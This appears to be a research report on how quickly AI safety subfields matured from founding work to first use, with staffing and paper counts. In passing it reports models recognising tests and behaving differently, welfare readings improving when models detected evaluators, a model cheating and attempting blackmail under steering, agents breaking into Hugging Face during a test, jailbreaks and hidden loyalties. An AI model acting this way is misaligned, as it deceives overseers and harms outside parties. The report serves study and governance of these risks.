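People disagree more about when interpretability began than about when the other subfields did. By 2016, researchers who study language had published analyses of what neural networks learn, and in 2018 they held a workshop that became one of the most popular in their discipline. Saphra and Wiegreffe complain that Olah's colleagues moved from image models to language models without engaging with this older community, and that newcomers often reinvented its methods. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dates the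 early era of the work to 2014. Barez and colleagues find precursors in the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that the units of a small network could learn to represent recognisable concepts.

The work since 2020 illustrates what Ord calls serial depth, because each step needed the one before. In image models, Olah's group found neurons that responded to wheels, others that responded to cars, and the connections between them. When he and Amodei left to start Anthropic, they turned to language models, where most neurons responded to many unrelated concepts. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which is called superposition. According to Amodei, superposition delayed progress for a while.

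Researchers got around this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's activity as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The method came from signal processing, and Barez and colleagues trace its roots back decades. Anthropic used it to find more than 30 million features in one of its commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers could then look for circuits, or chains of features that produce an answer. For instance, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, then one for Austin. A larger team might have adopted autoencoders sooner, but researchers still had to find features before they could trace the connections between them.

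Mechanistic interpretability was first used to help decide whether a product was safe to release in 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the technical report released with the model, says that its evaluations included tools from mechanistic interpretability for the first time. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) dates the report to about the end of September. That was five and a half years after Olah's first post on circuits, and Anthropic had made interpretability central to its research since its founding. A subfield without that kind of support from a company might have taken longer.

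The results are still limited. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million features were a small fraction. Barez and colleagues report in 2026 that the methods are hard to scale to the most advanced models, and that researchers lack shared standards for judging them and still debate how useful they are for safety. They note that many researchers had assumed that understanding a model would make it safer, but that this assumption is largely untested.

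In April 2025, Amodei asked whether interpretability would mature in time. He wrote that he would bet strongly on there being a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. That would be between 2030 and 2035, 10 to 15 years after Olah's first post. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's own goal was much more ambitious than his bet. It aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

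### Dangerous-capability evaluations

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or copying itself to other computers. Testers choose a harm, work out the tasks it would involve, give the model suitable tools and record how many of the tasks it completes. They do not need to know how the model works inside.

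In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, started a project to run tests of this kind. It tried them on GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The best-known paper proposing such evaluations as a general practice, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, came out two months later, in May. The subfield's tests were thus in use within about a year of its first dedicated team forming, and before the subfield had an agreed framework.

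The test project later became an independent organisation called METR. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) dates METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute to 2023. He estimates that the three employed 100 full-time technical workers in 2025.

There was demand for this work before the subfield existed. Companies had to decide whether to release each new model, and after ChatGPT came out, governments wanted information from sources besides the companies. The work also suited software engineers, who could build the tasks, and experts in fields such as biology, who could recognize a dangerous answer.

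By 2026 such tests were routine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes evaluations that the company ran before release, as its own safety policy required. Companies also act on the results. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as a larger model, Claude Opus 5, based on its assessment of what the new model could do.

But the tests may be getting less informative. Nolan reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test could behave differently than it would in ordinary use, and a tester who looks only at its behaviour may not notice. Interpretability could help if it becomes reliable enough, so the subfield that matured fastest may come to depend on one that is maturing much more slowly.

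### Adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is the study of how AI systems behave when someone is trying to fool them. In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misidentify what was in an image. Computer scientists had been studying how spammers get past filters since at least 2004, so 2013 is also a debatable founding date.

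Anyone with an image-recognition model and ordinary machine-learning skills could look for a new attack, and university groups around the world did, so it is hard to name a first dedicated team. In 2019, about five years after the founding paper, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme to develop defences against such attacks. The finding had clearly become usable by then, since a government was spending money because of it.

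Good defences proved much harder to find, because a defender has to anticipate every attack. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading conference, and broke six of them completely and one partly.

The same problem returned with language models, where users look for "jailbreaks", prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. In 2022 OpenAI described making models reliably refuse unsafe instructions as an open research problem. Three years later Amodei wrote that there were a huge number of ways to trick a model, and that developers could discover one only by trying it. Companies in 2026 still put filters and other protections around their models, but nobody has published a defence that stops every attack. More than twelve years of work by many capable people has made attacks harder but has not solved the problem.

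### AI governance

AI governance is research on how governments, companies and other institutions should control AI. Dafoe, whom Ord remembers setting out to found the field, published a research agenda in August 2018. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which he led, dates from the same year. But McAleese lists four older centres for research on AI and society, such as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, founded in 2016, so others could reasonably date the field's start earlier.

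First use is harder to date here than for the technical subfields, because officials rarely say which paper persuaded them. A clear case came in 2023, roughly five years after Dafoe's agenda, when the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute. Governments had already written AI strategies, but this was a new public body concerned with the most advanced models, and it hired people who had been working on the subject for years.

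ChatGPT made a large difference to this subfield. Of the 489 non-technical workers in McAleese's table for 2025, 195 were at organisations founded in 2023 or later, and 85 of those worked for new public bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States. As with bioethics, some people had already prepared advice when governments began asking for it. By 2025, more than 300 researchers listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022.

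However, governments can only require what someone knows how to do. Amodei argued in 2025 against making companies run interpretability checks, because it was unclear what a law should require. Evaluations were easier to write into policy because companies were already running them.

### Comparing the five

| Subfield | Founding work | First dedicated team | First use | Years from founding to first use | Standing in 2026 |
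|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | By 2017, at OpenAI and DeepMind | January 2021, in OpenAI's products | 3.6 | Standard part of training |
| Mechanistic interpretability | March 2020 | By 2020, at OpenAI | September 2025, in testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | Value for safety debated |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2022 | 2022, at the Alignment Research Center | March 2023, in testing GPT-4 | About 1 | Routine before major releases |
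| Adversarial robustness | December 2013 | No clear first team | 2019, in a US defence programme | About 5 | No complete defence |
| AI governance | August 2018 | 2018, Centre for the Governance of AI | 2023, in a UK government institute | About 5 | Government bodies employ specialists |

The median of five years depends on these founding dates. If the count starts in 2009 for human feedback, 2014 for interpretability, 2004 for robustness and 2016 for governance, the times become 12, 11, 15 and 7 years. Evaluations stay at about one year, and the median rises to 11. The earlier dates are more useful for estimating how long an idea takes to become useful from scratch, but a founder in 2025 or 2026 can build on decades of related work, so the later dates fit that case better.

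In four of the five cases, a dedicated team had formed by the time the founding work came out or within a few months of it, so getting started took little of the time. The two fastest subfields each had users who needed results soon and could use imperfect ones. An evaluation that covers only some dangers still helps a company decide about a release, and a model that follows most instructions is better than one that follows few. Incomplete interpretability is less useful, because a harmful plan could be in the part of the model nobody understands.

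Ordinary machine-learning skills were enough to begin work in all four technical subfields, so a shortage of skills explains little of the difference in how long they took. Robustness had plenty of people with those skills, and the problem remained hard to solve. Money explains some of the difference. ChatGPT brought governments into evaluations and governance, but human feedback was already in use by then, and interpretability had Anthropic's support from 2021.

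All five subfields survived, so their times are probably shorter than those of safety subfields in general. By contrast, no AI company is known to have used results from agent foundations, Nesov's main example of long-term research, in the way that companies use evaluations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, is the oldest organisation in McAleese's list, and he records its technical work as ending in 2024. The other three agent foundations organisations he lists had eight full-time workers between them. The subfield had committed researchers for more than twenty years, but nobody was waiting to use partial results.

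### How many people work on AI safety

McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. He put the growth rates at about 21 and 30 per cent a year. At a constant growth rate g, the time to double is

ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

which gives about 3.6 years for technical work and 2.6 years for the rest.

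In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese estimated the staff of each safety organisation from its website, LinkedIn and its publications, and he calls the final figures intuitive guesses. For earlier years he assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025, so Google DeepMind counts as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. A commenter thought at most 30 people in the world were doing this kind of research in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

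Inflated early numbers make growth look slower than it was. The 2025 post implies more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, whereas McAleese's earlier count was below 50. If there were 50, the technical field grew by about 32 per cent a year and doubled every two and a half years. The count would also omit people who started working on safety without joining a safety organisation. One commenter noticed that McAleese always revised his numbers upwards and suggested that the true technical total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200.

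The 30 per cent for non-technical work is even less certain. It comes from fitting a straight line to the numbers, but a line adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage falls as the field grows. A field that grew in a straight line from nearly nothing in 2010 to 500 people in 2025 would be adding about 33 a year and would need another 15 years to double. McAleese's separate counts rose much faster, from 100 non-technical workers in 2022 to 500 in 2025. Some of that increase is real and some comes from including more organisations, so the doubling time of 2.6 years is not a good basis for a plan.

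The count may also overstate the size of some organisations. One commenter on the 2022 version of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* said that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had well under 10 researchers focused on safety, but McAleese's 2025 table gives it 20. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the risks of transformative AI. However, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI counted about 18 technical staff, more than the 10 in the table.

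The field is small even by the higher estimates. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated from company staffing that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. One of McAleese's commenters estimated that the number of researchers making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If that is right, and the number working on technical safety is growing by 21 per cent a year, then the share of AI researchers who work on safety is shrinking.

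### How many papers they publish

Safety's share of the papers, by contrast, has grown quickly. One count covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model classified each paper as mainly about AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract.

| Year | Papers on safety | Safety's share | All accepted papers |
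|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

From 2023 to 2025, the number of safety papers rose more than sevenfold, doubling about every eight months. The biggest jump came in 2024. Most of that year's papers were written after ChatGPT's release, so the timing is consistent with the release drawing people into the field. The 2026 total is already higher than 2025's, even without NeurIPS papers.

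The headcount and the paper count differ partly because most of the new authors work outside safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder tracked in the count. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one. Academics and company researchers can write a safety paper without becoming full-time safety workers, and McAleese would not count them. This is encouraging for the field's ability to sustain itself, though it reveals little about how much of the work bears on the largest risks.

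The count depends on a narrow and somewhat fuzzy definition. Adversarial examples were already a popular research topic in 2019, so the classifier must have put most of that work in another category, probably reliability, to find only nine safety papers. The count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Only 9 of the accepted papers were about controlling AI systems that might be scheming, and 2 were about AI welfare.

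For the same reason, the number of papers is a poor guide to whether a subfield is usable. The count includes 657 papers on interpretability and only 55 on dangerous-capability evaluations, but companies were using evaluations more than two years earlier. The gap in staff is much smaller. McAleese's table lists about 122 full-time workers at interpretability organisations and 100 at evaluation ones, although it puts each organisation in a single category and so counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers as working on interpretability. Evaluators mostly write for companies and governments, so they have less reason to submit papers to conferences.

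### How long it takes to train someone

A doctorate usually takes three or four years in Britain and five or six in the United States. Someone who starts one in late 2026 will finish between 2029 and 2032. They may publish useful work before then, but an institution that needs graduates to fill its posts would have to wait.

Short fellowships are much quicker. MATS, one of the largest, began in 2021 and pairs participants with experienced safety researchers for about ten to twelve weeks. Some participants stay for another six months or more. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people, or 46 per cent, replied. Of these, 78 per cent were doing alignment research or related work. People who had left the field may have been less likely to reply. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing such work, the share would be about 36 per cent, so the true figure is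 probably between 36 and 78 per cent.

MATS also led 48 safety papers in the conference count, more than any other organisation, although the count treated a fellowship as a paper's host even when the paper mentioned it only in the acknowledgements. These results do not show that ten weeks are enough to train a researcher, because MATS selects applicants carefully and many can already program or have research experience. The fellowship therefore mostly redirects skills that took years to acquire.

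Redirecting trained people worked well for evaluations and interpretability, which could draw on a large supply of machine-learning engineers. It would work less well for a subfield that needs people who know both AI and a field like constitutional law, because there are fewer of them. A summer fellowship in such a subfield might still attract a good lawyer, but a summer is too short for her to learn machine learning or for an engineer to learn the law.

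Supervisors take longer to train than fellows. The researchers who competed with Chen and colleagues' agents averaged only 2.5 years in the field, so many people now doing this research are fairly new to it. Suppose a newcomer needs two years of research before supervising others, and each supervisor can take on two people at a time. If everyone stayed, a subfield with five supervisors could train ten people in its first two years and thirty more in the next two, for a total of 45 researchers. A subfield that started with one supervisor would have nine after the same four years.

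## What the subfields begun since 2024 have produced so far

AI companies began using ideas from AI welfare, gradual disempowerment, AI-enabled coups and safety cases within about a year of each subfield's founding text. Most earlier safety subfields took several years to get that far. But a company can adopt an idea long before anyone knows whether it works, and the four subfields have progressed unevenly. AI welfare has built up funding and training, while safety cases have come closest to determining which models a company may train. Nobody appears to have tested a remedy for gradual disempowerment outside a simulation, and work on coups has so far led mainly to rules about what AI models should refuse.

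### AI welfare inside the companies

AI welfare researchers ask whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and what people should do if they might. The subfield's founding text, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, came out in November 2024. In it, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and eight co-authors argued that conscious or morally significant AI was a realistic possibility in the near future, though they did not claim that any existing system could feel anything. They said companies should already acknowledge the issue, assess their models for relevant signs, and prepare policies for treating them well.

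Anthropic has since done some of each. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*, the company had supported the report and hired Kyle Fish, who co-wrote it, to work on the subject. In May 2025, six months after the report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a welfare assessment. Eleos AI, a non-profit that Long directs, had evaluated the model from outside the company. Later that year, Anthropic gave some models a "bail button" to end distressing conversations.

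The assessments became more elaborate in 2026. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* describes how Anthropic's staff interviewed Claude Opus 4.6 about its situation before releasing it. The model asked for a voice in decisions and occasionally expressed sadness about conversations ending. Staff also noticed "answer thrashing", in which the model switched back and forth between answers in apparent distress. Using interpretability tools, they found internal patterns suggestive of panic and frustration during this behaviour. The two-year-old subfield could use these tools because another subfield had spent years developing the methods.

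It is much less clear that these assessments measure welfare. According to a mid-2026 issue of the newsletter by Will, Mitch and colleagues, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 and argued that the model seemed to have learned how to answer welfare questions. He also pointed out that measurements of two later models' internal states looked markedly happier once the models detected that the welfare team was asking. Long, who worked on Eleos's evaluation, thought that Claude appeared to overstate what it wanted. The philosopher David Chalmers surveyed the available tests for consciousness and concluded that none can settle whether an AI system is conscious.

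Researchers can make some progress without settling that question. Rethink Priorities built a Digital Consciousness Model that scores AI systems on more than 200 indicators drawn from 13 competing theories of consciousness. It put the probability that 2024 AI systems were conscious at about 8 per cent. That figure depends on how much weight each theory is given, but the method at least shows which disagreements affect the answer. Anthropic's interpretability team identified 171 internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. When the team strengthened the pattern for desperation, Claude cheated and attempted blackmail more often, which is useful to know for safety whether or not Claude feels anything.

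The welfare assessments put few constraints on Anthropic. A test of whether a model could help make biological weapons can trigger extra protections, but the company has announced no welfare standard that a model must meet before release. Other companies have done less. As of their 2025 report, *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad knew of no other leading developer that had publicly acknowledged that current AI development might lead to conscious systems. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since written about how society should handle disagreement over AI consciousness, but this is research and not a change in how the company treats its models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wants developers to remove the appearance of consciousness from their products.

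### Laws, money and trained people

AI welfare has had little effect on public policy. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers mentions risks to non-human welfare, as some animal and AI welfare advocates had recommended. But in 2025 the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that, of 24 kinds of risk, AI welfare received the least attention in governance documents.

American state legislators have acted anyway, mostly to oppose the idea of AI rights. Idaho and Utah bar courts and agencies from recognising AI systems as legal persons, and Tennessee has excluded AI from its legal definitions of personhood. Lucius Caviola and Austin Smith interviewed 29 experts about how governments should deal with digital minds. Most thought it was too early to legislate, and all 27 who were asked about the state bills had concerns, for example that legislators might reach the wrong conclusion about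 whether AI can be conscious. Most of the experts also preferred to build institutions quietly, which would leave people outside the subfield to shape the early laws.

Funding and training have grown faster than political influence. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy and two other funders opened the first large funding call for work on AI consciousness and moral status. Longview opened another round in 2026, offering project grants, research fellowships and career-change fellowships. Longview's *Request for Proposals* (2026) also covers the legal position of AI systems and how society might respond to them. New organisations include Reciprocal Research, which does experiments on AI consciousness, and Cambridge Digital Minds, which studies its social consequences.

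Most of the training is short. Cambridge offered a week-long fellowship for 15 people in August 2026. Its organisers acknowledged in *Apply for the Digital Minds Fellowship* (2026) that the field was "still nascent" and that career paths were less clear than in AI safety. Neuromatch, a training organisation, offers a six-month part-time programme. MATS and two other mentoring programmes, SPAR and the Future Impact Group, have added projects on AI sentience. Newcomers also have an open-access book, *Emerging Questions in AI Welfare*, and an online course that began in May 2026.

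These programmes make it easier to enter the subfield, but they do not show how many people stay. The newsletter's writers, who include Caviola and Bradford Saad, also work in the field and may be inclined to see momentum. The research community is still small, as the count of conference papers showed. AI welfare research is usable, because Anthropic acts on it, but the subfield would have trouble supporting itself if Anthropic and a few philanthropists lost interest.

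### When experts expect digital minds

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. They asked respondents to consider only minds with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as great as a typical person's. The respondents were 18 specialists in digital minds, 18 people in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

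| By the end of | Median probability that someone has created a digital mind |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible at all, so the 20 per cent figure for 2030 mostly reflects doubts about how soon someone will build one. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. A larger survey that Caviola worked on had a more representative sample of AI researchers, and its median estimate was also a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Members of the American public gave the same date. The questions differed, and nobody has a track record of forecasting consciousness, but the agreement suggests that recruitment alone does not explain the result.

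On these numbers, a reliable test for digital minds that was ready in 2030 would have about an 80 per cent chance of coming before the first digital mind. Researchers could not count on much time once the first one appeared. When respondents were asked to assume that it was a machine-learning system created by 2040, their median estimate was that digital minds' combined capacity for welfare could equal that of a billion people within five years. A society that had no policy at the start might soon be making decisions about a very large population.

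The survey also bears on Dickens's argument that AI welfare can wait until advanced AI is available to help. About 89 per cent of respondents thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AI that matches people across most tasks. Caviola and Saad think this may partly reflect confidence that such AI is close, combined with uncertainty about digital minds. Even if respondents are right about the order, waiting carries a risk. Delaney argues, in a post that Will and colleagues summarise, that values and rules set early could last even if a later superintelligence understood the subject perfectly. The state laws on personhood are early examples of such rules.

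### Measuring gradual disempowerment

Since Kulveit and colleagues called for a measure of disempowerment, researchers have produced several, but most of them concern the influence of one person.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closest to measuring what is happening in practice. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who both co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations with AI that could give users a false picture of reality, lead them to judgements that were not really their own, or get them to act against their values. They rated the potential for each as mild, moderate or severe. Among conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, all three kinds of potential became more common, especially after May 2025. Mild potential for distorting reality was the most common, at about 5 per cent of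 these conversations by November 2025.

The increase is worth watching but hard to interpret. People who rate their conversations may not be typical users, and the trend could come from a change in who leaves ratings or what they talk about. The study also rates the potential for harm, not whether a user's beliefs or choices changed. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about societies, so its concerns can apply even to someone who keeps good judgement, because she can still lose political influence when the state no longer needs her taxes.

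A more mathematical approach treats influence as the connection between what someone does and what happens next. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) applies it to bystanders who lose influence when an AI assistant helps someone else. It uses a quantity called empowerment, which is the information that a person's actions carry about later events:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the person's action, S is the resulting state of the world, and H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a bystander chooses at random whether a door is open or closed. There is one bit of uncertainty about the door before the choice is known and none afterwards, so the bystander has one bit of influence. If an assistant then ignores the choice and sets the door at random, the bystander's influence falls to zero. A measure based only on which states remain possible would not change, because the door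 can still be open or closed.

The measure can also detect partial losses. If the assistant overrides the bystander half the time, the door still ends up as the bystander wanted three times out of four, but the influence falls from 1 bit to about 0.19 bits. It is debatable whether the bystander has lost four-fifths of what matters. The larger problem is scale, because a programmer can list every action and outcome in a small simulated world, but nobody can do this for a country's voters and consumers.

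*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (August 2026) considers an AI that can influence a person only through advice. It defines the person's loss as the gap between what they could have achieved at the start and what actually gets achieved. It also sets several conditions for a good measure of power, including that the AI's power must be zero if its advice changes nothing, and must equal the power of an AI that acts directly if the person always obeys. These requirements are sensible, but they show how much of the subfield's work still consists of settling definitions 19 months after *Gradual Disempowerment*.

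*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models whole institutions and compares possible remedies. It estimates how long institutions would take to lose their capacity irreversibly under several approaches, including one that makes decisions easier to contest. The model assumes that capacity erodes by 8 per cent a year and that disuse causes a further annual loss of 9 per cent.

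The evidence for these rates is weak. Some of it concerns organisations, such as a finding that they lose 5 to 15 per cent of their knowledge when they outsource work. Some concerns individuals, who reportedly lose 10 to 15 per cent of a skill each month when they rely on AI. Compounded over a year, that would be a loss of 72 to 86 per cent, many times the rate in the model. The model's sensitivity analysis covers annual erosion of 3 to 15 per cent. Erosion alone would halve an institution's capacity in about 23 years at the lowest rate and in little more than four at the highest. Because these assumptions are so uncertain, the model can help compare remedies but cannot show that any of them would work in a real ministry.

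Gradual disempowerment has produced a framework and some early measurements, but no tested remedy. Its founders have brought people together, for instance at a workshop in Vancouver in July 2025, but the subfield has no funding call or training programme comparable with those in AI welfare. Two of the founders also helped write the best data study, so it is hard to tell whether the subfield could continue without them.

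### Rules against AI-enabled coups

Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and officials who can ignore orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025, that advanced AI could remove this safeguard by doing these people's jobs. The head of a state or company could build an AI workforce personally loyal to them. Someone could secretly train a model to serve them and let it spread through the government and armed forces. A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a coup or hack its opponents.

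Forethought's proposed remedies include rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to powerful systems so that nobody controls them alone. The rules have made the most progress. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude includes helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate power among the few things Claude must never do. It gives a reason similar to Forethought's, that such seizures have needed many people's cooperation and that an AI's refusal should act as a comparable check. The constitution has practical force because Anthropic uses it to train Claude, as the Digital Minds Newsletter notes. It is unclear how much Anthropic took from Forethought, since the idea that soldiers can stop a coup by refusing to obey is much older than either document.

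This kind of rule protects best against customers. The constitution applies to the models Anthropic offers for general use, and a company's leaders could train another version for themselves. The people who wrote the rule, or their successors, could also change it. Guarding against these insiders requires checks that leaders cannot remove on their own, and companies have more reason to resist such checks.

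Some measures that companies have adopted for other reasons would also make it harder to hide a loyalty in a model. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines for training, for example, call for reviews of training data and tamper-proof records of what AI agents did. But OpenAI designed these measures to catch models that act against the company's wishes, and a model that secretly serves the chief executive might be following the wishes of the person in charge.

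Lawmakers have done less. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it defines those risks by deaths, injuries and property damage, not by an illegitimate seizure of power. Its whistleblower protections might help an employee who found a hidden loyalty in a model. Company rules are therefore the main safeguard, even though Taylor estimated for Forethought that the risk of a coup in the United States is highest if AI research is automated as early as 2027.

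### Safety cases reach the training run

Safety cases began in older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Its writers make a claim, such as that an aircraft can survive the failure of one engine, then present evidence and explain how it supports the claim. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, British regulations of 1992 required operators of offshore installations to prepare safety cases.

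Researchers proposed applying safety cases to advanced AI in 2024, and Joshua Clymer and colleagues published a detailed framework that March. In October, *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and counted training as part of development. In February 2025, Google DeepMind updated its safety policy to require an adequate safety case before the general release of a model that reaches certain dangerous capabilities.

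After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September. It proposed that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI did not claim that this documentation would be a full safety case. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

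The guidelines also set out a procedure, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. The training team explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically.

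The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these guidelines do not cover deployment. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company said that its requirements were slowing releases. That is stronger evidence of use than the September proposal, though it still comes from OpenAI.

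Outside organisations have started to check some of the claims. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, for assessments it described as "complementing our safety cases". Apollo's assessment resembles a small safety case. A team of six will spend four months testing whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

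Apollo will publish its conclusions, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, which was to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators the same access as employees.

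Older industries also show how a safety case can fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, and Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that they had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for thirty years. OpenAI's dissenting report is a sensible protection against this mistake, provided that its author can criticise colleagues' work without being penalised. AI developers also face a problem that the Nimrod engineers did not, because a model that detects a test can produce misleading evidence even if everyone prepares the case honestly.

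In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure that the September plan would be enough, but thought it would be a huge improvement if OpenAI carried it out fully. Governments do not yet require it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed levels of capability, but left open who would enforce this.

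The safety case subfield can recruit from the older discipline of safety engineering. Shaun Feakins and his co-authors work at York, in a centre that trains doctoral students in safe AI, and one of them belongs to the law school. Safety engineers still have to learn about AI, but the subfield does not have to create its own profession, so it is more likely to sustain itself than the other three.

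### From founding text to first use

The ideas behind all four subfields predate their usual starting dates. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza defended rights for AI systems in 2015. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* described people gradually losing control as AI systems pursued measurable targets. Dafoe's 2018 agenda for AI governance listed lasting totalitarianism among the extreme risks. As in the comparison of earlier subfields, the table records the first clear use by a company or government.

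| Subfield | Founding text | First use | Months from founding text | Years from older work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare | November 2024 | May 2025, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 10, from Schwitzgebel and Garza |
| Gradual disempowerment | January 2025 | January 2026, a study of conversations by Anthropic researchers and others | 12 | 7, from Christiano's essay |
| AI-enabled coups | April 2025 | January 2026, Claude's constitution | 9 | 7, from Dafoe's agenda |
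| Safety cases | March 2024 | February 2025, Google DeepMind's safety policy | 11 | 33, from the British offshore rules |

The median time from founding text to first use is 10 months, compared with about five years for the earlier subfields. Counting from the older work raises the median to eight and a half years. The 10-month figure is also low partly because the definition of use is generous. Two of the four first uses are written policies and one is a study, whereas OpenAI's customers were using a new kind of product when human feedback reached them in 2021. Like the earlier comparison, the table leaves out subfields that failed.

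Ideas spread fastest when one company could adopt them easily and without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic needed no law to interview a model or add a prohibition to its constitution. Reducing gradual disempowerment would eventually require changes to taxes, employment and elections, which no laboratory can make alone. Personal connections also helped. Anthropic hired someone who co-wrote the AI welfare report, and its researchers worked with two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Anthropic accounts for three of the four first uses, so a change of leadership or priorities there could undo much of this progress.

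OpenAI's experience with safety cases suggests that an accident can persuade a company to accept a more demanding idea. As in bioethics, the work had been done before it was needed. Proposals had been available for more than two years when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company published its guidelines about two months later.

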